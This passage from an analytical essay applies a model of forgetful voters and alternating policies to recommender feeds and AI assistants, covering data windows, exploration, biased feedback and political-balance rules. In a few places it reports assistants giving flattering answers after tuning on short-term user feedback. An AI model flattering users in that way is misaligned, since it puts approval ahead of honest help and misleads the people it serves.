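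*Is Sliding Window All You Need?* (2026) reaches a similar view from experiments with training schedules. Whether revisiting old interactions helps depends on how quickly users' intentions change, how long their histories are and how sparse the data is. The amount of computation also matters. Verachtert (2023), in *Temporal Dynamics in Online Recommender Systems*, points out that a model that takes too long to train can be out of date by the time it is ready. The Yandex engineers limit the data for their live model to several weeks because its training reprocesses a user's whole history for every request, which would take too much computation over many months.

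Levy and Razin argue that forgetting can help voters. Suppose both parties offer policy l, and policy r improves without anyone noticing. Voters who never forget still have strong evidence that r is worse, so they may keep preferring l for a very long time, even if they know that the world sometimes changes. When voters forget, the parties occasionally diverge, r eventually wins an election, and voters discover the improvement by accident. For some values of the policies, when changes are rare, forgetful voters who don't know that change is possible end up with the better policy more often than voters who know and never forget.

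Levy and Razin also suggest, without developing the idea, that people who know the world changes might deliberately discard old evidence. Engineers at Shopify and YouTube Music do something similar. This makes premise 1 more plausible for recommenders than for voters, because an engineer who sets a 28-day window builds forgetting into the system.

Short windows would also make the cycle much easier to observe than it is in American history. With a 28-day window and suppliers who react within days, a feed could go through several cycles in a year.

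### Converting fading weights to effective memory

A platform that gives old data less weight, instead of cutting it off, has no obvious K. Effective memory supplies one: it is the length of a plain window that carries the same total weight. If weight halves every h days, data of age a has weight 2^(−a/h), and the total over all ages is

∫₀^∞ 2^(−a/h) da = h / ln 2 ≈ 1.44h.

A half-life of seven days therefore corresponds to a plain window of about ten days. If YouTube Music applied that half-life inside its 28-day window, the cutoff would remove one sixteenth of the total weight, leaving about nine and a half days.

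This figure can badly understate how long a comparison lasts. Suppose a feed recorded a million reactions to commentary before the last commentary video disappeared. Fading reduces the weight of every reaction equally, so their average stays the same. The feed's estimate moves back towards its starting guess only when the remaining weight of the reactions is no longer much larger than the weight of the guess. If the guess counts for as much as 100 reactions, the two weights become equal after 93 days, because a million has to halve about 13.3 times to reach 100. A feed with an effective memory of ten days could therefore still distinguish commentary from explainers two months after the last commentary video disappeared.

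A voter in the model sees only one outcome per period, so fading would leave her with almost no evidence much sooner than it would a platform. For the cycle to survive fading, the weights on old observations must fall much faster for a platform with a million observations than for an electorate with five. A hard cutoff removes old evidence completely. In the YouTube Music case, the training data would contain no evidence about a format 28 days after the format last appeared.

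Weights that carry over from day to day are harder to convert. In the simplest case, each day's training moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards the new data. Yesterday's data counts 0.9 times as much as today's, the day before's counts 0.81 times as much, and the total again comes to ten days. But this works only while new data about the same thing keeps arriving. If nobody posts commentary, the numbers specific to a commentary channel may receive no updates, and the feed would keep using its old estimate of that channel indefinitely.

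However, most of a modern recommender's weights serve many kinds of content at once, so training on explainers can also change its predictions about commentary. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that is trained every day on same-day interactions and is meant to adapt while preserving its existing capabilities. That aim makes sense only if daily training can damage those capabilities. Such damage is a form of forgetting, but it may differ from the voters' kind. A voter who has forgotten policy r returns to a definite starting guess, whereas a model that has drifted may rate commentary too high, too low or about right.

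So premise 1 is well supported for recommenders in the sense that recent data dominates training. But the cycle requires that a system lose its ability to compare an absent option with the current one, which is much less well supported.

### The several memories of an assistant

Pretraining, the initial training on text, gives an assistant its longest memory. The text may span decades, and developers rarely repeat this stage because it costs so much. The model learns from many examples of tact and bluntness, for instance, and from what people have written about both.

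Preference data, the ratings and comparisons used for tuning, can give an assistant a memory of user feedback of any length. The memory is long if the developer reuses every comparison ever collected, and short if the developer tunes each version only on the last few months of ratings. If the set never changes, the assistant loses no old feedback and gains no new feedback. Assistant developers generally publish much less about the age of their ratings than recommender engineers do about their logs, so outsiders can seldom tell which of these cases applies.

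OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in its April 2025 update. Short-term feedback is a user's immediate reaction to an answer, as opposed to how the answer turns out for her later, so the admission doesn't settle whether older feedback is forgotten. A company could store ten years of immediate reactions, or use only last week's reports on how people fared a year after taking its advice.

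Some assistants also store notes about individual users, such as a person's job or a request for brief answers, and these notes can last for years. But a note that one user likes blunt advice is no evidence about whether blunt advice works better for people in general, so it preserves that comparison only for her.

Regression tests are questions that a developer saves and runs on every new version to check that it has not become worse at something. They can preserve old lessons for a very long time with little effort. *Trinity* (2026) describes an equivalent for a recommender. After training a new model on the latest data, engineers compare it with the live one. They replace the live model only if the new one ranks items more accurately overall and does not noticeably worsen the match between predicted and actual clicks.

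How much of the past such a check preserves depends on the data in it. If engineers score the new model on last week's clicks, the check covers nothing earlier than last week. A company could keep a thousand saved arithmetic problems for twenty years, but they would contain no information about tone.

### Restarting from the same checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. A developer preparing a new version of an assistant can restart from the original pretrained checkpoint or continue from the previous version. Writing θ₀ for the pretrained weights and θ_t for the version released in period t, the two procedures are

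restart: θ_t = Train(θ₀, ratings from the last K periods)

continue: θ_t = Train(θ_{t−1}, ratings from the last period).

Restarting training from the same initial model with only the last K periods of ratings closely matches the Levy–Razin voters, who begin every election from the same starting belief. Here too, a rating older than K periods has no direct influence on the weights. This produces the cleanest forgetting of any procedure, but there is no forgetting if the developer restarts with all the ratings ever collected.

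Ordinary training also resembles those voters in taking past choices as given. If the logs contain only explainers, the training procedure fits them without accounting for the possibility that an earlier version of the system chose explainers because commentary did badly. Engineers can correct for some of this with methods such as inverse propensity scoring, which reweights logged examples to offset the way the platform presented them. The YouTube Music team tried several variants, but training became unstable and they never tested the method on live users.

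The comparison fails in two ways, and the first could stop the cycle. The voters start with equal guesses for both policies, but a pretrained model is unlikely to start out neutral. It might favour soothing answers over blunt ones before anyone has rated either, and the penalty that keeps a tuned assistant close to its starting model would reinforce this preference. If this built-in gap were larger than the polarization threshold ρ, the assistant would return to the same default whenever recent ratings stopped favouring one style, and a supplier who preferred the other style would gain nothing by diverging.

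The second difference is that developers eventually replace the checkpoint. The new one's pretraining text may include news reports and complaints about how an earlier version behaved, so evidence that had dropped out of the ratings could return through pretraining.

### Which memory decides

Pretraining and saved tests suggest an obvious objection: an assistant with such long memories never really forgets, so premise 1 fails. Levy and Razin have an answer, because they also consider an electorate in which some groups remember further back than others. Each group j has a memory of K_j periods, a believed gap D_j between the policies and a political weight w_j, with the weights adding up to 1. The weight depends on the group's size and on how consistently its members vote on policy and not on other things. When every group leans towards l, the parties agree if

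w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … > ρ.

They diverge if the sum is smaller.

In the earlier example, ρ is 2/3, and the believed gap is 1 for groups that remember both policies and 0.5 for groups that remember only l. Suppose people who remember 3 periods have 50% of the weight, those who remember 10 have 30%, and those who remember 100 have 20%. After 3 periods of agreement on l, the first group has forgotten r. The weighted sum of the believed gaps falls to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, which is still above ρ, so agreement continues. After 10 periods, the second group has also forgotten r. The sum falls to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, which is below ρ, so the parties diverge. The consensus phase therefore lasts 10 periods, even though a fifth of the weight still belongs to people who know exactly how the policies compare.

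Proposition 6 generalises this result. When outcomes are almost free of noise and Assumption 1 holds, there is always one pivotal group, and consensus lasts exactly as long as that group's memory. If the third group's memory grew from 100 periods to 1,000, the parties would still diverge after 10. Once the parties diverge, the third group's knowledge raises party L's chance of winning from 75% to 80%, so the polarization phase lasts about five periods on average instead of four, and the better policy stays in force longer.

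In this example, agreement ends once groups with more than two thirds of the weight have forgotten. The fraction depends on what people believe after forgetting. If they expected no difference between the policies, as under the scale-free starting belief, one third would be enough.

A long memory somewhere in an assistant prevents the cycle only if it has enough influence over the choice on which suppliers might diverge, so its existence alone doesn't refute premise 1. Although pretraining uses far more data than tuning does, that doesn't by itself give it more influence. Pretraining probably dominates when an assistant answers a chemistry question, but recent ratings may matter more to whether it sounds blunt or soothing, because much of tuning is meant to shape an assistant's manner.

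A small difference in the influence of recent ratings can determine whether suppliers diverge. Suppose the voters' numbers apply here too, ratings from the last three months account for 70% of the influence on tone, and everything else preserves the comparison permanently. When the ratings no longer include the alternative, the weighted gap falls to 0.65, just below the threshold, and suppliers diverge. If recent ratings account for 60%, the gap falls only to 0.7, and suppliers agree forever. Nobody has measured these shares for a real assistant, and a rough guess would not be precise enough to distinguish the two cases.

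Also, the parts of an AI system often act one after another instead of voting, and a weighted average can then mislead. The Yandex recommender has one component that proposes tracks and another that ranks them. Engineers train the first on several weeks of requests. The second learns to reproduce the scores of a larger teacher model, which they trained on a year of listening and refresh daily. Suppose a genre vanishes for two months and the first component stops proposing it. The teacher may still have learned that listeners liked the genre, but the ranking component only scores what the first one proposes. Forgetting would then keep the genre out, whereas in the voting model it lets the forgotten policy back in.

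A regression test acts more like a veto. If a company saved questions that distinguish good blunt advice from good soothing advice, and refused to release any version that failed them, the test could preserve an agreement even after the ratings stopped reflecting it. Tests that cover only arithmetic and coding would have no effect on the choice between blunt and soothing advice. Levy and Razin mention that bureaucracies may remember longer than voters do, but leave their effect for later work. An engineer who remembers why the company abandoned a style three years ago could play a similar role, as long as she stays and has a say in what the company releases.

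The preference data is the most likely pivotal component for tone, at least in a company that tunes on recent ratings and has no saved test of tone. The company could check this by doubling the age limit on its ratings and changing nothing else. If the ratings are pivotal, the assistant should keep to an agreed style for about twice as long. If its behaviour doesn't change, either another component is pivotal or there was no forgetting cycle.

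## What user feedback reveals when the options are alike and when they differ

A learner that discards old data loses a comparison only if new data stops supplying it. A feed that deletes every click after 28 days can still compare commentary with explainers, as long as each month's clicks include both. The cycle therefore depends on premise 2, that agreement among suppliers cuts off the comparison, and premise 4, that disagreement restores it and lets the better option win.

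### Why one option's record says little about another

A recommender can learn from a thousand clicks on explainers how well explainers do, but it can learn from them how well commentary would do only if something links the two. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, study this limit for a greedy algorithm, which always picks whatever currently looks best. In a classic failure case, the algorithm tries each option once, and by bad luck the best option returns 0 while another returns 1. The algorithm never picks the best option again, so it never gets the data that would correct the mistake.

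They prove that the greedy algorithm succeeds from any starting data only if the true average of each inferior option is enough by itself to prove that option inferior. Two options whose averages add up to a known total meet this condition. In the voting example, voters who knew that the two values sum to 6 could work out the value of r without trying it. They would always see the full gap of 1, and the parties would agree permanently. Without such a link, the record of an inferior option can be consistent with that option being the best.

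Differences between users sometimes provide the link. Slivkins and colleagues show that the greedy algorithm can succeed when the situations are sufficiently diverse and a linear formula connects them. A personalized feed might show explainers to most people and commentary to a few, and so keep collecting data on both. Premise 2 is more plausible for choices that a supplier makes once for everyone, such as an assistant's default tone.

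*Breaking the Loop*, by YouTube Music's engineers, describes the problem in a working system, where repeated plays of familiar tracks give the ranking model little information about tracks it has not yet shown. The model also gives new releases low default predictions, so they rank below better-known music. In the voting model, voters' ignorance about r helps party R, whereas here a lack of data about a new track keeps it off the page. If a creator who returned to commentary got the same low default prediction, forgetting would prolong the agreement.

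Users can lack comparisons too. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), an analysis of chat logs, finds that people settle into a narrow range of ways to prompt an assistant. If a mediocre prompt still gets an acceptable answer, they have no sign that a better prompt would have gotten a better answer. Some will try a rival service, but *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) stresses that groups whose members learn from one another may need organized exploration even when each member explores individually.

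Companies face a similar gap even after they diverge. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models platforms that draw on one pool of users, each of whom picks the platform that serves them best. If one assistant is blunt and its rival soothing, each company collects ratings from people who chose its style, so neither learns directly how the other style would suit its customers. In the voting model, by contrast, every voter experiences the other policy when the government changes.

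### How much a small difference teaches

Suppliers rarely offer exactly the same thing, so even when they broadly agree, there is usually some difference to learn from. But in the continuous version of Levy and Razin's model, the noise doesn't shrink along with that difference, so smaller differences are harder to learn from.

It also takes more comparisons to detect a preference between two answers when the answers are more alike. Suppose a fully blunt answer earns one point more reward than a fully soothing one. Under the logistic formula for reward models, people would prefer the blunt answer about 73% of the time. If the answers differed only a tenth as much in tone, and the reward difference shrank in proportion, people would prefer the blunter one 52.5% of the time. It takes about 19 comparisons to distinguish 73% from a coin toss by two standard errors, and about 1,600 to distinguish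 52.5%.

Voters who remember five outcomes could never collect that much evidence, but a company with many raters could do so quickly. Learning is still possible when the options nearly agree, but it takes much more evidence. Filtering can do more damage. If a model's owner removes every blunt answer before users see it, more ratings will not show how users would have rated those answers. *The Alignment Game*, by Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, models retraining on outputs that both the owner and the users have filtered.

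### What a little exploration preserves

The strongest objection to premise 2 is that platforms run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions, and explore without waiting for suppliers to disagree. *Online Matching* (2023) describes a Google system that explored with at most 2% of user traffic. The experiment in *PIE* (2023) kept exploratory videos to roughly 6% of those shown on Facebook Watch, a video service. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes another deployed Google system, which decides how much exposure to give each new item.

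Even a much lower rate could stop the cycle. Suppose the memory window holds 1,000,000 interactions and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are trials of the alternative. If each trial has noise with a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard error of 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. The current option's average comes from the other 999,000 interactions, so it adds almost no error to the comparison.

In the voting example, the true gap is 1 and the polarization threshold is 2/3, so the estimate would have to be wrong by more than ten standard errors before suppliers could diverge. Even with only 36 trials, the threshold would be two standard errors from the true gap. Under these assumptions, the suppliers would keep agreeing no matter how quickly the feed discarded old data, because each new window would include the comparison.

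Differences in clicks are often much smaller relative to the noise. Suppose viewers click on 5% of explainers and 5.5% of commentary videos. With 1,000 trials of commentary, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, which is larger than the difference. With 10,000 trials, or 1% exploration, it falls to about 0.2 points. Exploration also has to grow with the number of things to explore. Online Matching doubled its exploration traffic from 1% to 2% when its graph of candidates was enlarged.

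Exploration must also include the option in question. A feed that tests new songs or little-known videos may never test commentary, and it can't show commentary that nobody makes. The results must then enter the training data. The Facebook Watch experiment separated these steps. Some users saw exploratory videos and others did not, and one of its two models trained without the data from exploration.

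The objection is stronger for assistants, since a developer can generate both a blunt and a soothing answer to the same question at any time. Assistants also vary their answers from one attempt to the next, which provides some accidental exploration. Retraining may preserve or destroy this variety. In the mathematical model in *NOVA* (2026), retraining keeps producing untried options if it stays anchored to a persistent base distribution, but can lose them otherwise.

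### Effects that the click log misses

Defenders of premise 2 can reply that some effects appear only when a whole population uses a design. Suppose a feed full of angry commentary gradually makes the public distrust the platform. Showing one user in a thousand explainers instead would not reveal how public trust would change if everyone saw them, because that user still hears the same complaints and reads the same news coverage as everyone else.

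A simple equation shows why more users may not help. Write the outcome for user i in period t as

y_it = β + η_t + e_it,

where β is the average effect of the design in use, η_t is a shock that hits everyone, such as a scandal, and e_it is specific to one user. The average over n users has variance σ_η² + σ_e²/n. As n grows, the second term vanishes and the first stays the same. An ordinary A/B test removes the shared shock by subtracting one group's result from the other's in the same period. But that works only if the design affects each group separately. If the effect spreads to everyone, the company must compare different periods, and a million users give it roughly one observation per period. It is then in much the same position as the voters.

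Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) faced a version of this problem in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, which tested exploration on a short-video platform with billions of users. In an ordinary test, both groups of users draw on the same videos, so the control group also benefits from any improvement in the supply. Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users, for instance by letting 5% of users explore 5% of the videos. Exploration more than doubled the number of videos that later received more than 100 positive interactions within a week. Over three months, the number that passed thresholds from 10,000 to 10 million rose by about half. The gap in the weekly measure kept widening because creators in the exploration group made more videos that found an audience.

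An ordinary test can miss how suppliers respond, but a better one can measure some of that response on a small scale. A company can't split its public reputation in the same way.

Delay is a separate obstacle. An effect that takes months to appear can still yield thousands of observations if it occurs separately in each user. Online Matching reports a 0.04% gain in daily active users, measured by keeping some users on the old system for several weeks. However, if an effect takes six months to appear and the system trains only on the last 28 days of data, the click that caused the effect will no longer be in the data when it appears.

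Even a well-run test can also miss a difference between options because of how people have used them in the past. Li (2026) points out in *When Both Sides Adapt* that people who have learned that an assistant handles a certain task badly may stop asking for it. A new version that does the task well will then show little benefit at first. If suppliers have long offered similar options, users may have to change their habits before any experiment can reveal what the alternative offers.

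This reply saves premise 2 for outcomes such as public trust, but it weakens the case for premise 1. The evidence that recommenders discard old data concerns clicks, plays and purchases, and a model trained on those signals has no data on public trust. Managers and users might observe public trust, but the age limits on click logs aren't evidence of how long people remember. If each observation takes six months, a memory of five periods lasts two and a half years. Any resulting cycle would depend largely on people's decisions and be far slower than one in a feed that retrains every week.

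### Getting stuck is different from cycling

Retraining without enough exploration can do harm without producing a cycle. In *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, Banihashem, Collina and colleagues model an AI system whose developer retrains it greedily on data from its users. The users adapt to the system, and their prompts only partly convey what they want. The researchers deliberately make the problem easier by assuming that the AI and its users have the same goals.

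Even so, the system can explore too little and settle on a poor outcome, and this has a positive probability in every version of the problem studied. In some versions, the system ends up strictly worse than before retraining began. This supports the part of premise 2 about missing comparisons. But both failures end in a stable outcome, and nothing in them leads the system to try the better option again.

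Forgetting could free such a system, but only under further conditions. If the greedy algorithm that excluded the best option after one unlucky 0 has a finite memory window, the 0 eventually drops out and the algorithm falls back on a default guess, say 0.5. It then tries the best option again if the current option averages 0.4, but not if the current option averages 0.6. In the voting model, party R brings the forgotten policy back even when voters expect slightly less from it. A system with no supplier in that role may keep choosing the worse option even after the misleading feedback has dropped out of its memory.

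Exploration doesn't guarantee a return either. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a simulated platform that explores periodically still converges on one recommendation. Changing tastes can strengthen this tendency. In *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) simulated a user whose interest in an item rises after each click and falls each time the user ignores it. The user's interests kept drifting further from their starting point even when the system chose items at random. If people behave like this, a long period of agreement on explainers could make regular viewers like explainers more and widen the measured gap between the options during the consensus phase. But in the voting model, the believed gap has to shrink for the parties to diverge.

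### When feedback measures the wrong thing

Voters in the Levy–Razin model observe an outcome that matters to them, and although random shocks can mislead them, these average out over time. Clicks and thumbs-ups measure benefit only indirectly, and their errors can consistently favour one option. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models one cause, in which an impulsive part of the user's mind decides how long to stay engaged. A person can spend an hour on videos she would rather have skipped, and that hour still counts in the videos' favour. Audits of X's feed suggest that the problem is real, as does OpenAI's experience with flattering answers.

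The effect on the cycle depends on the size of the error. Suppose explainers are worth 3.5 to viewers and commentary 2.5, with the same threshold of 2/3 and starting guess of 3 as before. Also suppose the feed measures engagement, which gives commentary a bonus because anger holds attention.

A bonus of 0.2 changes little. When the data covers both explainers and commentary, the measured gap is 0.8, still above the threshold, so creators agree on explainers. When the data no longer includes commentary, the gap falls to 0.5 and creators diverge again.

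With a bonus of 1, both kinds score 3.5, so creators diverge even when the feed has plenty of data on both. The polarization phase fails to end because, although feedback lets the feed compare the two kinds again, the comparison no longer favours the better one. More data doesn't help, since the error is in what the feed measures.

With a bonus of 2, commentary scores 4.5, a full point more than explainers, and creators agree on commentary. When explainers drop out of the data, the feed compares 4.5 with its starting guess of 3. The polarization phase ends as usual, but the gap is now 1.5, which makes the consensus on the worse option permanent. Under the scale-free starting belief, a learner expects an unseen option to do about as well as the one it knows. Creators would then diverge after each period of forgetting and return to commentary each time. A biased proxy can thus preserve a forgetting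 cycle but reverse the model's prediction about which option suppliers agree on.

An accurate measure of success can also favour the worse option if better service changes what users ask for. In an invented example by Li, two assistants produce usable drafts of routine emails equally often, but one produces far more excellent drafts. Its users come to trust it and bring it harder requests. It produces usable drafts for 70% of hard requests, against 30% for the other assistant. Yet its overall success rate over two rounds is about 81%, against 87% for the other, because most of its second-round requests are hard. A company that ran an A/B test on this measure would choose the weaker assistant. Giving both assistants the same mixture of requests would correct the mistake.

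Two competing companies could therefore see the same difference between their assistants and draw opposite conclusions, in which case their divergence need not end in agreement. According to Li, such reversals cannot happen if the difference in quality on identical requests is large compared with both the shift in what users ask and how unevenly the new model performs across tasks.

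## How designers' goals and competition change the cycle

Once feedback no longer distinguishes between two options, suppliers can diverge, but they do so only if they prefer different options. In the voting model, party R returns to policy r after K periods of agreement because it prefers r. If both parties preferred l, they would keep offering it no matter how much voters forgot. Premise 3 therefore requires suppliers with opposing preferences, and there are several possible examples in AI.

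### Who could play the two parties

Creators on one platform, such as those who make explainers and those who make angry commentary, are the closest match to competing political parties. But unlike an election, which puts one party in power, a feed shows both kinds of content at once. If commentary gets a quarter of the views, the feed collects data on it from the first day, whereas voters can't see how party R governs until it wins.

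Sharing the audience leaves the polarization threshold ρ unchanged if a creator's payoff is proportional to views, because a guaranteed 25% share of the views is then worth as much as a 25% chance of getting them all. But sharing shortens the polarization phase in the low-noise example from an average of four periods to one. With K = 5, the creators would agree about five-sixths of the time, compared with five-ninths in the voting model. A platform also has thousands of creators, and some will make commentary whatever it earns. As long as the feed shows their videos to a few people, the platform can keep comparing commentary with other videos.

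The reading in which users are the forgetful party fits rival platforms and model developers. The policies these companies favour need not be political. A company that sells advertising gains from long sessions, while one that charges a flat subscription gains from short sessions because it pays for the computation behind every answer. Levy and Razin note that their results also hold when a party values its favourite policy more if it implements the policy itself. This version probably describes a developer better than the basic model does, since a developer has more reason to care about its own assistant's answers than about a rival's.

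Teams within one company can also have opposing aims. A growth team might favour a flattering assistant and a safety team a candid one, and launch reviews would decide between them as elections decide between parties. Reviewers who look only at recent test results could forget why they once rejected flattery. However, one manager usually has authority over both teams and can order a test of either design at any time.

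A designer with no rival cannot produce this model's cycle. It has no competitor to lose users to, so it can offer its favourite option permanently, whatever they remember. If it has no favourite and only follows its feedback, it may get stuck on one option, but nothing in the model would make it alternate between options.

Personalization can make answers from a single company's chatbot differ, even without competition. In *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (CITP Blog, 2026), Princeton researchers had 167 ChatGPT users in five states send the same election questions through their own accounts. For each user, ChatGPT answered every question twice with its memory of the user on and twice with it off. Turning memory on changed the answers by 0.16 standard deviations more than ChatGPT's ordinary variation between runs. The change leaned towards the user's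 own party by 0.08 standard deviations, which could be chance (p = .07).

### Three regimes from the same beliefs

Both parameters in the threshold, ρ = 1/(2ζ(1 + α)), have counterparts among AI suppliers. α becomes the value of winning users relative to the value of pursuing one's own agenda. ζ becomes how predictably users follow quality, as opposed to habit, price or brand. Suppose users' beliefs are the same as in the voting example, with a gap of 0.5 when they remember only the better option and 1 when they remember both. The outcome then depends entirely on the suppliers' incentives and users' responsiveness:

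| ζ | α | ρ | Users remember one option (gap 0.5) | Users remember both (gap 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | Suppliers diverge | Suppliers agree | Cycle |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 | Suppliers agree | Suppliers agree | Lasting consensus |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.14 | Suppliers diverge | Suppliers diverge | Lasting polarization |

In the second row, a supplier that returned to the forgotten option would have a 25% chance of winning, but its expected payoff would be 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, less than the 1 it can expect from matching its rival. In the third row, the supplier of the worse option has only a 10% chance of winning when users remember both options. It still diverges, because its expected payoff of 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11 is more than the 0.05 it would get from matching.

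Levy and Razin prove in their online appendix that the second regime ends in lasting consensus. They do not cover the third regime because they assume throughout that the true gap exceeds ρ, but its outcome follows from the threshold rule as long as noise is low. Longer memory would not change whether suppliers agree in either regime, so a researcher who doubled the memory window and saw no effect would have ruled out the cycle in that setting, but users might still forget.

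With these beliefs, the cycle appears only when ζ(1 + α) lies between 0.5 and 1. At ζ = 0.5, α must be below 1, which means suppliers must care more about their agenda than about winning users, and few companies do. If users follow quality only loosely (ζ = 0.25), α can be between 1 and 3, so ordinary commercial firms could produce the cycle.

Users' beliefs about an option they have forgotten matter just as much. Under the scale-free starting belief, which favours neither option, a supplier that returns to its favourite has the same even chance of winning as if it matched its rival, so it loses nothing by diverging. Even a company with an α of 100 would therefore follow a slight preference of its own. Commercial pressure prevents the cycle only if users still lean against the forgotten option.

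### What different objectives change

A designer's objective can affect the cycle through α, through the feedback or by removing options altogether.

| Objective | Value of winning users (α) | Feedback | Options offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | High if use brings revenue | Favours whatever holds attention | No direct limit |
| Stated satisfaction | High if unhappy users leave | Closer to what people say they want, though flattery can raise it | No direct limit |
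| Accuracy | Lower if the company accepts losing users who dislike true answers | Saved answer keys can replace recent ratings | Excludes known falsehoods |
| Political balance | Little direct effect | Graders apply a written rule | Excludes one-sided answers |
| Political agenda | Low | The owner can overrule users' ratings | Keeps a slanted option available |
| Approval across divides | Little direct effect | Counts support that both camps share | No direct limit, but one-sided content ranks low |

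Companies that pursue engagement and companies that pursue satisfaction both have reason to follow their users, but they can end up offering different content. Suppose one video platform counts minutes watched and its rival asks viewers what they want more of. Neither has an agenda. If commentary holds attention but viewers say they want explainers, the platforms will diverge and stay apart, even with perfect memory. A shared comparison can bring two suppliers together only if they learn from roughly the same measure of success.

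Aiming for accuracy interferes with forgetting more directly, because saved answer keys remain usable after the ratings expire. But answer keys cover only facts, so suppliers could agree on every factual question and still cycle in tone or emphasis.

### Written rules of political balance

Several large developers now publish rules on political balance. OpenAI's rule is that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". To measure bias, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five political slants for each topic (*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, 2025). A GPT-5 model graded the answers for faults such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the assistant's own. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. This result is a self-assessment, since OpenAI designed the test and supplied the grader.

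Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes two methods that Anthropic uses to shape how its assistant, Claude, handles politics. Anthropic gives Claude standing instructions before each conversation, and it uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that come closer to written traits, such as answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. The reward depends on traits that Anthropic wrote, which do not expire the way user ratings do in a 28-day window. If every developer set its assistant's politics this way, forgetting old user ratings could not make the assistants diverge politically.

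The rule covers only Anthropic's own service. Companies that use Claude in their own software through its API may configure it to reflect their own values. Some of these companies could become opposed suppliers even if the AI developers never do.

Before the 2026 midterm elections, *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) compared the policies developers had published for their chat assistants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promised some form of neutrality or balance, while Meta published nothing specific to its assistant. It did not test whether the assistants followed the policies.

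The United States government has added a financial reason for political balance. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a White House budget office memo, tells federal agencies to put two requirements in new contracts for language models. Models must be truthful on factual questions, and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. In May, the Energy Department's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026) passed the memo on to the department's contracting officers.

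A small penalty for partisanship can end the cycle. If a supplier loses c whenever it offers its slanted favourite, it diverges only when the believed gap is below ρ(1 − 2c). In the example with ρ = 2/3, a penalty of 0.125, one eighth of the value the supplier places on its agenda, lowers this threshold to 0.5. Any larger penalty keeps the suppliers in agreement even after users have forgotten the alternative.

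It is doubtful that the memo imposes such a penalty. Hickok (2026) objects that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. Developers may still respond to the political mood behind it. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* interprets Anthropic's traits, which include respect for "traditional values and institutions", as an adjustment to current American politics. The memo also expires after two years unless the budget office renews it. If assistants diverged in early 2028, the memo's expiry would be an obvious explanation, and a researcher would have to rule it out before attributing the divergence to forgetting.

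ChatGPT's behaviour around the midterms shows how easily a policy change could be mistaken for the start of a new phase of the cycle. CITP Blog compares answers from before and after the vote. When users named a priority and asked which candidate suited it, ChatGPT picked a candidate in 2 of 576 answers before the election and 34 of 616 after it. When users asked for voting advice, 78% of its answers before the vote cited Democracy Works, the official voting-information service that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, and none did afterwards. The researchers had put the later questions in the past tense, which may account for some of the change in advice. The sudden loss of the citations looks more like the result of OpenAI ending a special arrangement for the election.

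### Ranking by approval across divides

A platform can also build balance into its ranking by rewarding content that people on both sides of a divide approve of. X uses this idea in Community Notes, a feature in which users write notes that add context to posts and other users rate the notes. Its basic model predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

rating = μ + a_u + b_n + f_u·f_n.

Here μ is the average rating and a_u measures how generously the user rates. The algorithm infers f_u and f_n, the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, from patterns in past ratings. When a note appeals mainly to one camp, the product f_u·f_n accounts for the high ratings from that camp and the low ratings from the other. The remaining approval, b_n, does not depend on viewpoint, and X shows a note to everyone only if b_n is high enough.

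A simpler version for a feed would score each kind of content by its value to the camp that likes it less. Suppose explainers are worth 3.5 to both camps, while commentary that flatters one camp is worth 5 to that camp and 2 to the other. Both kinds average 3.5, so if the feed ranks by the average, there is no gap between them and creators with opposed favourites permanently disagree. If it ranks by the lower value, explainers score 3.5 and commentary scores 2. The gap of 1.5 is well above the threshold of 2/3, so creators agree on explainers.

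But once nobody makes commentary, its lower value also drops out of the data. If the feed then falls back on a starting guess of 3, the gap shrinks to 0.5 and creators diverge again. In this example, ranking by approval across divides turns lasting polarization into a forgetting cycle. The ranking corrects the measure of success but doesn't preserve the data needed to compare commentary with other content, so the platform would still need exploration or a longer memory.

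Community Notes is weak evidence about how such a feed would behave. It selects which notes appear under posts, while X ranks the posts themselves by predicted reactions. A creator whose note isn't shown loses much less than one whose post loses its place in the feed, so Community Notes puts less pressure on creators to change their style.

### Shared aims and shared slants

AI developers may not favour opposing positions. They want many of the same customers and, as Fortune (2025) describes, face the same procurement rules and the same risk of complaints about bias hurting their business. If their aims are alike, they have no reason to diverge when users forget.

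Several comparisons have found the similarity this objection predicts. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides and scored how often each model helped both sides equally well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 89%. Only Meta's Llama 4, at 66%, was far from the rest. A Claude model graded the responses, although results were broadly similar when GPT-5 graded them.

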